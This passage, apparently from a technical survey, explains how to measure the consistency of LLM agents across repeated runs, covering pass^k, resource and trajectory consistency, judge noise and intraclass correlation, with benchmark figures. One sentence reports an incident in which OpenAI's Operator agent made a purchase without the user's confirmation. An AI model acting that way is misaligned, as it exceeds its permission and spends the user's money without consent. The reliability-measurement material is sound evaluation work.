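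The idea in the appendix does work for a benchmark as a whole. If the average score is 80%, the average within-query variance can't exceed $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, and it reaches that limit only when every query has a success rate of 0.8. Dividing the actual variance by this limit and subtracting the result from one gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. This removes accuracy from the measure, but D also scores 0, and so would a system that solved every query 99% of the time, which few users would call unstable. The measure is also undefined for a system that is always right. Neither version is very useful unless the success rate is reported with it.

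The formula for $C_{\text{out}}$ also has a small upward bias. With $n$ runs, it gives on average the true value plus $1/n$ of the distance between that value and 1. Five runs of A would give about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and a system that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0. The bias is easy to correct because pass^1 minus pass^2 is an unbiased estimate of the average within-query variance. Anyone with those two published figures can therefore calculate the corrected value, $1-4(\text{pass}^1-\text{pass}^2)$, without seeing the individual runs.

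### Stable answers at unstable cost

A system can be right every time and still be hard to budget for. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that might use 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. Their measure of *resource consistency* is

$$C_{\text{res}}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right),$$

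where $R$ is the set of resources (such as money, time and calls), $\mu_r$ is the average use of resource $r$ over the repeated runs, and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Dividing by the average makes cents and seconds comparable. The measure uses only successful runs, so that an agent which gives up early doesn't look erratic for that reason.

Suppose three successful runs of the canal query cost 4, 5 and 6 cents. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so resource consistency for money alone is $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. If the runs cost 1, 1 and 13 cents, the average is still 5, but the score falls to 0.25. A scheduler that sometimes calls the checker once and sometimes sends the work back to the searcher six times would produce the second pattern, even if every run gave the answer 45.

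### What the reliability study found

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which all now have successors. Each model worked as a single agent on two benchmarks and attempted every task five times.

GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit found errors in the other 24. They also compared the steps agents took from run to run, which requires different measures.

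Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest ones didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks. *Key Findings*, the study's results page from Princeton University's SAgE team, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as "substantial across all models". Resource consistency was also low, especially on GAIA, and for most models it got worse on harder tasks. Gemini and many of the Claude models took more actions on hard tasks, which made their costs less predictable.

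The study found that as GAIA's tasks got harder, consistency rose steadily for some models and fell steadily for others. It mostly found no dip in consistency at medium difficulty, where one might expect outcomes to vary most because easy tasks should always succeed and impossible ones always fail.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be true, but the way consistency is measured could also explain the result. A weak model that fails a task in all five runs gets the highest consistency score on it, while a stronger model that solves it in two of the five gets a lower score. Part of the apparent loss of consistency may therefore come from a gain in ability.

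Temperature settings complicate comparisons between older and newer models. The researchers set temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) don't expose the setting and ran with their providers' defaults. Some recent models therefore had a source of variation that the researchers had removed from older ones. Reasoning models were still generally more reliable overall than the others, though their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. The researchers also used only one *scaffold* (the program that gives a model its tools and runs its loop of actions) for each benchmark, so the results could differ with another.

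### Figures from late 2026

More recent benchmarks report repeated runs of newer models, but they too test single agents or, in one case, models without tools. The same formulas apply to a multi-agent system because they depend only on whether each run succeeded, but the figures below don't show how stable such a system would be.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, inserted faults that slow down seven applications, each made of many cooperating services. A coding agent then had to restore each application's speed without breaking it. The score for a task is the percentage of the lost speed that the agent recovers. The study ran three models in each of three scaffolds, and each of the nine configurations attempted all 65 tasks three times.

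The best configuration averaged 42.0 points over three passes, scoring 46.0, 44.1 and 36.0. The runner-up averaged 40.2, scoring 46.6, 34.8 and 39.3. With only one pass, the runner-up could have ranked first or well down the list.

The standard deviations over the three passes ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points across the nine configurations, but this probably isn't evidence that the configurations differed in stability. With only three passes each, nine equally stable configurations would often show a spread about this wide.

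Here too, the total score was stable even though results on a single task could vary widely. Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max had one of the smallest standard deviations in total score, 1.3 points, but scored 0, 0 and 75.3 on one hotel-booking task. In the two failed runs, the agent read the code, blamed an excess of small messages between services, and did not fix the real bottleneck, a shared database. A 75-point swing on one of 65 tasks changes the total by little more than a point.

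Bank-World reports the most detailed counts. Rupawalla gave four models 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as reconciling payments or working out what a borrower owes, and ran each task eight times. Half the tasks are a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated bank employee supplies information, approves requests and changes instructions along the way. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every scored requirement that applies. The last column below shows outcome consistency, calculated from Rupawalla's figures with the corrected formula.

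| Tasks and model | Success rate | Tasks with mixed outcomes | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single assignment: Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 19 of 25 | 76% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Single assignment: Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 11 of 25 | 68% | 24% | 0.63 |
| Single assignment: Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 19 of 25 | 80% | 4% | 0.30 |
| Single assignment: GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 12 of 25 | 80% | 32% | 0.57 |
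| With employee: Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 18 of 25 | 76% | 4% | 0.35 |
| With employee: Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 16 of 25 | 72% | 8% | 0.42 |
| With employee: Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 of 25 | 88% | 0% | 0.18 |
| With employee: GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 9 of 25 | 56% | 20% | 0.75 |

On the tasks with an employee, Opus and Sol resemble the hypothetical A and B. Their success rates are almost equal, but Sol succeeded in all eight attempts on five tasks, while Opus did so on only two. Grok has the highest pass@8 and the lowest pass^8 on these tasks. It solved 22 of the 25 at least once but none in all eight attempts.

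The single assignments show that pass^k depends on both accuracy and stability. Sol has a higher pass^8 than Opus because it solves more tasks, even though its outcome consistency is lower. Raising the average success rate to the kth power can give a very poor estimate of pass^k. Sol's average of 55% gives an estimated pass^8 of 0.8%, but the measured value is 32%.

These are small samples, and each task accounts for four points of pass^8, so a different set of tasks could easily change the order of the models. The simulated employee also adds noise, because a language model (Grok 4.7) interprets the agent's messages and writes the replies. A change in the employee's wording can lead an agent to take different actions, and the resulting variation appears in the table as the agent's own instability.

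Some benchmarks now make repeated success their main score. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on controlling a simulated robot arm, with three attempts per task from the same starting position. A short task counts only if all three attempts succeed (pass^3). For longer tasks, the score uses the attempt that completed the fewest stages, which is a sensible way to extend the idea to partial success. GPT-6 Astra got 100% on the easy short tasks and 40% on the hard ones, where every other agent got 0%. But the main results give only these strict scores, so an agent with 0% may have failed every attempt or succeeded in two out of three on every task.

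Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, consists of questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues put 544 questions to 18 models six times each, allowing no tools and only one reply each time. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the main measure is the probability that a model answers all four correctly in four runs each, which requires sixteen correct answers.

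GPT-6.2 Astra came first by this measure with 92.4%, although it answers 97.8% of individual questions correctly. Hardly any of this drop comes from instability. On individual questions, its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so four runs of the same question gave mixed results only 0.4% of the time. Astra mostly fails the same variants every time, which is a lack of robustness. The lowest-ranked model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave mixed results 31% of the time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs and half from questions that it failed in only some.

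More reasoning before the answer helped some models greatly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low reasoning effort to 67.6% at the highest setting, while its chance of getting at least one of the sixteen right stayed close to 100%. Reasoning effort made almost no difference for Gemini 4 Neon.

The failure rates don't carry over to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it at least once in four tries. The questions are therefore of a kind that language models get wrong, though they weren't chosen to defeat most of the 18 models, which came out later.

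### When the grader makes a system look unstable

pass^k is very sensitive to mistakes in grading, because one wrongly failed run spoils the whole streak. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct runs at random, a perfect system would have a pass^8 of only 85%. Two language models that graded the same Bank-World attempts disagreed about full success on 2.2% of the single assignments and 1.4% of the tasks with an employee.

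An error in the answer key fails every correct run of a task alike, so it distorts measured stability less than an error that depends on how a run unfolds. That may be why Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty τ-bench tasks raised accuracy across the board but did not reliably raise consistency. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that one general-purpose agent often ended its customer-service conversations in a way that never triggered the grader. The benchmark had scored only about half of the agent's runs and stored the rest as failures. Grading the missing half, with no new runs, closed a 13-point gap to a specialized agent. If such an agent triggers the grader in some runs of a task but not in others, it will appear to succeed and fail at random, even if it did the work correctly every time.

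## Measuring whether repeated runs give the same answer by the same path

All the measures in the previous section need someone or something to decide whether a run succeeded. Developers can instead compare runs with one another, which works even when nobody knows the right answer and also shows when a system moves from one wrong answer to another.

### Short answers

*Agreement* is the probability that two independent runs of a query give the same answer, right or wrong. If the system gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, two runs both give it with probability $p_a^2$, so

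$$A=\sum_a p_a^2.$$

Suppose the canal system returns 45 with probability 0.40, 35 with probability 0.35 and 55 with probability 0.25. Its agreement is 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345, so two runs match about one time in three. A grader that records only right or wrong would treat 35 and 55 as the same result, and would give two runs the same grade 52% of the time.

With $n$ runs, of which $c_a$ gave answer $a$, the share of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate:

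$$\hat A=\frac{\sum_a c_a(c_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If ten runs return the answer 45 seven times, 35 twice and 55 once, then 44 of the 90 ordered pairs of different runs match, so the estimated probability that two runs give the same answer is 0.49. Summing the squares of the observed shares gives 0.54, which is too high because it counts every run as matching itself.

*Entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread:

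$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log_2 p_a.$$

Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes, and 1.56 bits for the three canal answers, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three answers. It gives more weight to rare answers than agreement does. If a system returns 45 nine times in ten and 35 otherwise, agreement is 0.82 and entropy is 0.47 bits. If its errors are instead spread evenly over ten other numbers, agreement barely changes, to 0.81, but entropy rises to 0.80 bits. A developer who has to track down the cause of every wrong answer might care about that difference. But ten runs will miss most of the rare answers, so entropy calculated from a few runs tends to be too low. Agreement is better for small samples because even two runs give an unbiased estimate.

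Neither number means much without knowing how many answers were possible. Random guessing between yes and no already produces an agreement of 0.5.

### Long answers

Two reports on the same topic will almost never match word for word, so the comparison has to allow for degrees of similarity. If $s(r_i,r_j)$ is the similarity of answers $r_i$ and $r_j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the *mean pairwise similarity* over $n$ runs is

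$$\bar S=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}s(r_i,r_j).$$

Choosing $s$ is the difficult part. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) lists the usual options. *Exact match* scores 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, which turns $\bar S$ into $\hat A$. *Word overlap* counts shared words or phrases. *Embedding similarity* uses a model to convert each text into a list of numbers (a vector), then takes the *cosine* of the angle between the two vectors. *Entailment* uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. Bouchard and Chauhan run such a model on the two texts in both orders and subtract the average probability of a contradiction from 1.

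Word overlap can rate contradictory answers as more similar than answers that mean the same thing. Suppose an airline's agent writes "This ticket is refundable under the fare rules you accepted when booking" on one run and "This ticket is not refundable under the fare rules you accepted when booking" on the next. The sentences share 12 of their 13 distinct words, a similarity of 0.92. On a third run, the agent writes "You can get your money back, since the terms you agreed to permit it". This means the same as the first answer, but the two share only 2 of their 23 distinct words, a similarity of 0.09.

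Embeddings often have the same problem, even though they are meant to capture meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its negation, but 0.96 with a version that only added "very well". In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a check that compares rewritten instructions with the originals. The check passed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one with a cosine of 0.96 that replaced "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness.

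A system could say "withhold" in five of ten runs and "administer" in the other five, with otherwise identical wording. The mean pairwise similarity of its answers would be 0.98, but their pairwise agreement on the decision would be only 0.44.

Some embedding models do better. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two strongest models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. An entailment model scored 83% on one set of texts but only 53%, about chance, on a set written separately. The test sets were too small to rank the methods, with ten pairs in each category of the main one, but the results do show that a developer should test a similarity measure on reversals from the intended application before relying on it. Where an answer contains a clear decision, it is safer to extract the decision and calculate agreement on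 that.

Similarity scores can miss differences in meaning between answers. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) put 739 questions about software products ten times each to a deployed documentation assistant, a single agent that decides what to search for. The average similarity was 0.90 on BERTScore, an embedding-based measure, and 0.49 on BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. Gupta and colleagues conclude that repeated runs typically convey the same answer in different words, but a language model that compared the answers judged 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs (24%) not equivalent.

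Many of those pairs differed only in completeness. But when asked what a development sandbox is, one run answered that production sandboxes "cannot be reset" and another that they "can be reset, with caution". Among 1,454 non-equivalent pairs whose searches were essentially the same, the language model found 185 with contradictory facts. The researchers didn't check the other non-equivalent pairs for contradictions, so there could be more.

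### Whether runs take the same path

Two questions about the path need separate measures: whether runs use the same kinds of action, and whether they use them in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues answer the first with *distributional trajectory consistency*. For run $i$ of task $t$, let $\mathbf p_t^{(i)}$ be the share of actions of each type. With $T$ tasks and $K$ runs of each,

$$C^d_{\text{traj}}=1-\frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_t\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}\!\left(\mathbf p_t^{(i)},\mathbf p_t^{(j)}\right).$$

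JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far two distributions $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ are from their average $\mathbf m$:

$$\text{JSD}(\mathbf p,\mathbf q)=\frac12\sum_x\left(p_x\log_2\frac{p_x}{m_x}+q_x\log_2\frac{q_x}{m_x}\right).$$

It is 0 if the two runs have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have no type of action in common.

*Sequential trajectory consistency* uses the *edit distance* $d_{\text{lev}}$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions, $\mathbf a_t^{(i)}$, into another:

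$$C^s_{\text{traj}}=1-\frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_t\sum_{i<j}\frac{d_{\text{lev}}\!\left(\mathbf a_t^{(i)},\mathbf a_t^{(j)}\right)}{\max\!\left(|\mathbf a_t^{(i)}|,|\mathbf a_t^{(j)}|\right)}.$$

The table applies both formulas to the canal system, comparing a run that goes searcher, solver, checker with two alternatives.

| Other run | Same kinds of action | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, checker, solver | 1.00 | 0.33 |
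| Searcher, solver (no check) | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Swapping two steps lowers the order score more than leaving out the check does, although leaving out the check is probably worse for the user. The first score also does not depend on run length. A run that goes through the whole cycle five times has the same mix of actions as a run that goes through it once, so the pair scores 1.

Rabanser and colleagues found that their single agents scored substantially higher for consistency in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them, a pattern they call "what but not when". The formulas guarantee the direction of this gap, because two runs always differ at least as much in edit distance as in their mix of actions. Only the size of the gap is evidence about the agents.

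In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded which agents and components called which others in 12 multi-agent systems, with at least 20 runs of each. Pairs of runs had an average similarity of 0.86 in which calls occurred and 0.65 in the order of calls. These measures differ from Rabanser's and don't guarantee that either score will be higher, so this is better evidence that the order of calls varies more than which calls occur. However, the researchers grouped the runs by system, and some systems can receive varied inputs, so the averages may include differences between queries as well as between runs.

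One travel-planning system scored 1.0 on both measures because its agents always take turns in a fixed order. A developer can therefore get a perfect path score by not letting the scheduler choose the order. The score doesn't show whether the travel plans matched.

*Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (2025) represents each run's steps as a graph and compares runs by counting the edits needed to turn one graph into another. This suits systems whose agents work in parallel, because putting their steps in a single ordered list can make two equivalent runs look different.

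### The same tools with different inputs

The path scores above treat every search as the same action, whatever the agent searches for. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* measures the consistency of tool choices and inputs separately. Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs in total. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.0.

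*Tool sequence similarity* is the order score above, applied to the names of the tools. *Argument consistency* compares the inputs, or *arguments*, that two runs supply at the same step. If $f$ and $f'$ are the two sets of named values, such as a recipient and a subject line, the score for that step is

$$\frac{|f\cap f'|}{|f\cup f'|},$$

and the overall score averages this over all pairs of runs and all steps that both runs reached.

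Mean tool sequence similarity was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90), and mean argument consistency was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.74). These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because all six models did the same 19 tasks, so the results are not independent.

Yagubyan also tested how reliable the tool score is. A *split-half* test divides each task's runs into two halves and checks whether they give similar scores. The correlation was 0.66, which Yagubyan calls moderate. If that figure comes directly from halves of five runs, the reliability of a ten-run score is about 0.80 after the standard correction. The averages are therefore fairly reliable, but a score for one model on one task is not. Yagubyan reports no split-half correlation for arguments.

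The tool score (0.87) and the argument score (0.69) use different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that arguments are less stable than tools. Suppose two runs send an email with the same recipient and body but different subject lines. They share two of four distinct values, so the argument score for that step is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the subject and body matched but one email went to the wrong person. If the runs call different tools at a step, the argument score usually falls too, so it partly measures the choice of tools. Yagubyan acknowledges this overlap.

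Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered both scores. Argument consistency was 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the others, while tool-sequence consistency was 0.79 and 0.89. This is expected, since a vague request has several reasonable interpretations.

Yagubyan reports that 60% of the differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps. This is weak evidence that early decisions are especially unstable, because even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, which left few later steps at which runs could first differ.

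### When a different path matters

Different paths are harmless if they are equally good ways to reach the same result. Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding agent that adds input checks to a login form. It might start with the web page, the server or the tests, and produce good code each time. An agent that can take several paths may also cope better when one is blocked.

Yagubyan's data suggest that changes in the choice of tools deserve more attention than changes in the arguments passed to them. When the similarity of tool sequences was above roughly the median, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was below. Argument consistency had no detectable link with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign, but this goes too far, because the sample is small. The measured correlation was 0.12, but the true one could be about as strong as the 0.32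 measured for tools. The effect also depends on which argument changes, since a different search phrase is usually harmless but a different recipient is not.

Path variation is one source of the unpredictable costs measured by resource consistency. In Gupta and colleagues' study, 89.8% of the runs that found the right documentation page kept searching. Differences in those extra searches can't affect whether a run found the page, but they do affect what the run costs and may change what else goes into the answer.

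Auditing is also harder when the path varies, since one recorded run doesn't show whether a refund agent always checks a customer's identity. In Rabanser and colleagues' coding example, the work is harder to review and undo when the order of edits changes.

Actions with side effects need the closest attention, since sending an invitation twice does harm, unlike reading a calendar twice. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that comparing paths could have given warning of an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. That would work only if the agent did ask for confirmation in other runs, because an agent that never asks would be perfectly consistent. When actions have side effects, a sensible path measure would compare only the actions that change something and the checks that should come before them.

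Bouchard and Chauhan use a language model to check whether two complete runs reach the same outcome, which avoids penalizing valid alternative routes. The score is the share of repeat runs that the model labels equivalent to the original. They tested several ways of predicting whether a single agent had succeeded at its task, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Comparing runs was often the best approach, and the equivalence score and a simple overlap of action types usually ranked highest among the comparisons. No approach worked well in every case. The original run used temperature 0 and the three repeats used 0.7, so the score reflects the change in temperature as well as run-to-run stability. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that trains a neural network to estimate, partway through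 a run, how far repeat runs will diverge.

Researchers also compare paths to look for the cause of a changed answer. For each pair of runs with non-equivalent answers, Gupta and colleagues found the first step at which the runs differed. It was a search step in 43.9% of pairs, and in 20.1% it was specifically the number of searches the agent launched in the first round. But they excluded pairs with equivalent answers from this analysis. Those runs may have differed in their number of searches just as often, in which case the difference would not explain why the answers changed.

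### When the judge varies too

Many of these measures use a language model as judge, and the judge's random errors lower agreement just as they lower pass^k. If a judge sorts answers into "refund" and "no refund" and errs 10% of the time, a perfectly stable system will appear to have an agreement of 0.82.

Researchers can measure this noise by having the judge score the same record several times. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and a separate prompt for each criterion, such as the quality of the agent's plan. The judge scored each record five times on a scale from 0 to 1. One set of 59 records came from a research system in which a manager agent delegates to a search agent, and another set of 31 came from a single coding agent.

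Their main statistic is *Krippendorff's alpha*,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between repeated scores of one record and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between scores drawn at random from all records. Perfect repetition gives 1 and chance gives 0. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, explain why raw agreement isn't enough. If a judge gives one of two labels 95% of the time, two verdicts will match by chance with probability $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

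The table gives a selection of Jia and colleagues' results. The last column is the standard deviation of the repeated scores, averaged over records.

| Records and criterion | Judge's prompt | Alpha | Average SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research system: efficiency | Original | 0.934 | 0.053 |
| Research system: plan quality | Original | 0.628 | 0.171 |
| Research system: plan quality | Rewritten for consistency | 0.814 | 0.078 |
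| Coding agent: efficiency | Original | 0.618 | 0.041 |
| Coding agent: tool calls | Original | 0.829 | 0.078 |
| Coding agent: tool calls | Rewritten to catch more errors | 0.539 | 0.118 |
| Coding agent: tool calls | Rewritten again for consistency | 0.743 | 0.085 |

The two efficiency rows show why both statistics are necessary. The judge's scores varied slightly less for the coding agent, yet alpha was much lower. This is probably because the coding records received similar scores, so small fluctuations were large compared with the differences between records.

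An automatic search for prompts that reduced the spread of scores produced more detailed scoring rules and made the plan-quality judge much more consistent. For tool calls, an earlier optimization had lowered alpha from 0.829 to 0.539. The search raised it to 0.743, which Jia and colleagues report as a 38% improvement. The original prompt was still the most consistent of the three, although it caught fewer errors.

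Judge noise adds to whatever variation the system itself has. If each run receives one score $Y$, then

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_{\text{runs}}\big(\mathbb E[Y\mid\text{run}]\big)+\mathbb E_{\text{runs}}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid\text{run})\big].$$

The first term is the system's instability and the second is the judge's. Suppose plan-quality scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 over repeated runs, which is a variance of 0.04. With the original prompt, the judge would contribute about 0.03 of that, so a perfect judge would remove most of the apparent instability. Scoring each run several times and averaging divides the judge's contribution by the number of scores, if its errors are independent.

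Other judges are noisier. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with fixed settings. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 for deciding whether a summary was faithful to its source, and from 0.27 to 0.56 for choosing the better of two conversations. In the German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026), the uncertainty from a judge's repeated scores was about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

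Switching off random sampling makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate. On the summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier's best judge had a balanced accuracy of 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% on an average run with sampling, and 80.6% by majority vote of three sampled verdicts. Rerunning a judge can't remove errors that it makes every time, but a second judge may reveal some of them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), verdicts from one judge matched 86% of the time at temperature 1.0, while those from different judges matched 76% of the time.

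## Separating run noise from differences between queries, and predicting stability on unseen ones

A benchmark score depends partly on chance, both in how the runs went and in which queries were included. Repeating the benchmark shows only the variation between runs, because the queries stay the same. A developer who wants to predict how a system will do on other people's queries has to account for both sources of chance.

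### Two levels of chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the queries in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population. Query $i$ has a success rate $p_i$. The *between-query variance* $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success rates across the population, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average within-query variance, the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$. With $N$ queries and $R$ runs of each,

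$$\text{Var}(\text{mean score})=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NR}.$$

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the population's true average. Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of runs overall, with a between-query variance of 0.12 and a within-query variance of 0.09.

| Queries | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
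| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |

Adding queries shrinks both terms of the formula, but repeating runs shrinks only the second, so with 100 queries the error cannot fall below 3.5 points however many times each is run. To estimate the average precisely, it is therefore better to run new queries than to repeat old ones, until no new queries are left.

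One run per query gives no information about stability. The results of a single pass have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 whether the system always solves the same 70% of queries or solves every query 70% of the time. Separating run noise from differences between queries takes at least two runs per query, and judging the stability of any particular query takes many more.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove run noise. If a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-query variance is 1/12 and the within-query variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives whichever answer it favours, so each success rate becomes 0 or 1. The within-query variance disappears, but the between-query variance rises to 1/4. The total variance of a single pass is therefore still 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce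 it.

### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between queries:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

The ICC is 0.57 in the example above. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose it as a measure of an agent's consistency. They ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The last column of the table is calculated from their published ICC and between-query variance.

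| GAIA level and model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-query variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest): GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Level 1 (easiest): GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Level 2: GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Level 2: GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Level 3 (hardest): GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Level 3 (hardest): GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

On the hardest questions, GPT-5's results varied more than twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the doubled ICC that GPT-5 is much more consistent. GPT-4o fails nearly all of these questions, so its scores differ little between them, which lowers its ICC. For right-or-wrong results, the ICC is the same as the accuracy-adjusted consistency measure discussed earlier, so it too can be 0 for a system that is almost always right. Mustahsan and colleagues do recommend publishing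 the within-query variance alongside the ICC, and the variance is the number to use for judging stability.

They also found that the ICC falls as runs accumulate, from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64 for GPT-4o on the hardest level, and they advise at least 32 runs for such tasks. Most of this fall comes from their formula. They estimate the between-query variance from the variance of the questions' averages, but with $R$ runs per question that variance also includes $\sigma_w^2/R$ of run noise. Subtracting this term removes most of the bias. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this kind of corrected estimate to compare agent configurations within a task.

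That study also gives the reliability of an average over $R$ runs, $R\cdot\text{ICC}/(1+(R-1)\cdot\text{ICC})$. With an ICC of 0.57, averaging five runs raises the reliability to 0.87, so most of the variation between the queries' averages would come from real differences between queries rather than run noise. Mixing easy and hard task types raises the ICC without making the runs more stable, so the ICC should be calculated separately for each type.

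### Comparing two systems on the same queries

Usually the question is whether a new scheduler beats the old one. If both versions answer the same queries, a hard query lowers both scores, and much of the luck of the draw cancels. For systems A and B,

$$\text{Var}(\text{difference})=\frac{\text{Var}(p_A-p_B)}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2+\sigma_{w,B}^2}{NR}.$$

Suppose both versions have the variances from the first example and their per-query success rates have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible if only the scheduler changed. With 100 shared queries and one run each, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, compared with 6.5 if each version had its own 100 queries. Five runs per query reduce it to 2.4 points with shared queries, but only to 5.3 with separate ones. Repeated runs reduce the error much more in a paired comparison than in measuring one system, because pairing leaves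 mostly run noise.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run noise usually outweighs question noise in paired comparisons of real models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points with neither pairing nor averaging over runs. Either one alone reduces it to 8 points, and both together to between 2 and 4.

When each version has been run only once, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the queries on which the two versions differ. Suppose the new scheduler fixes 12 queries out of 100 and breaks 5. The test statistic is $(|12-5|-1)^2/(12+5)=2.1$, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, even though the score rose by seven points. A system with a within-query variance of 0.09 would change its result on about 18 of 100 queries if the developer ran it twice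 without changing anything, so 17 changes are not evidence that the new scheduler had any effect.

The number of runs needed to detect a difference rises steeply as the difference gets smaller. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs of their 500 software-repair tasks, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. These figures account for run noise but not for whether the gain would hold on a different 500 tasks.

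Wang also finds that, with only a few existing runs, run noise can be estimated far more precisely from the results of individual queries than from the spread of the total scores. In a simulation of 100 questions with five runs each and a success rate of one half, using individual results made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller, so the estimated run noise would typically be off by about 3% instead of 70%.

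### Error bars for pass^k

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, extend the two-level model to pass^k and to groups of related tasks. They distinguish a system's average on a particular benchmark from its average on tasks of that sort. Enough runs will remove nearly all the uncertainty about the first average, but even infinitely many runs won't reduce the uncertainty about the second that comes from which tasks were sampled.

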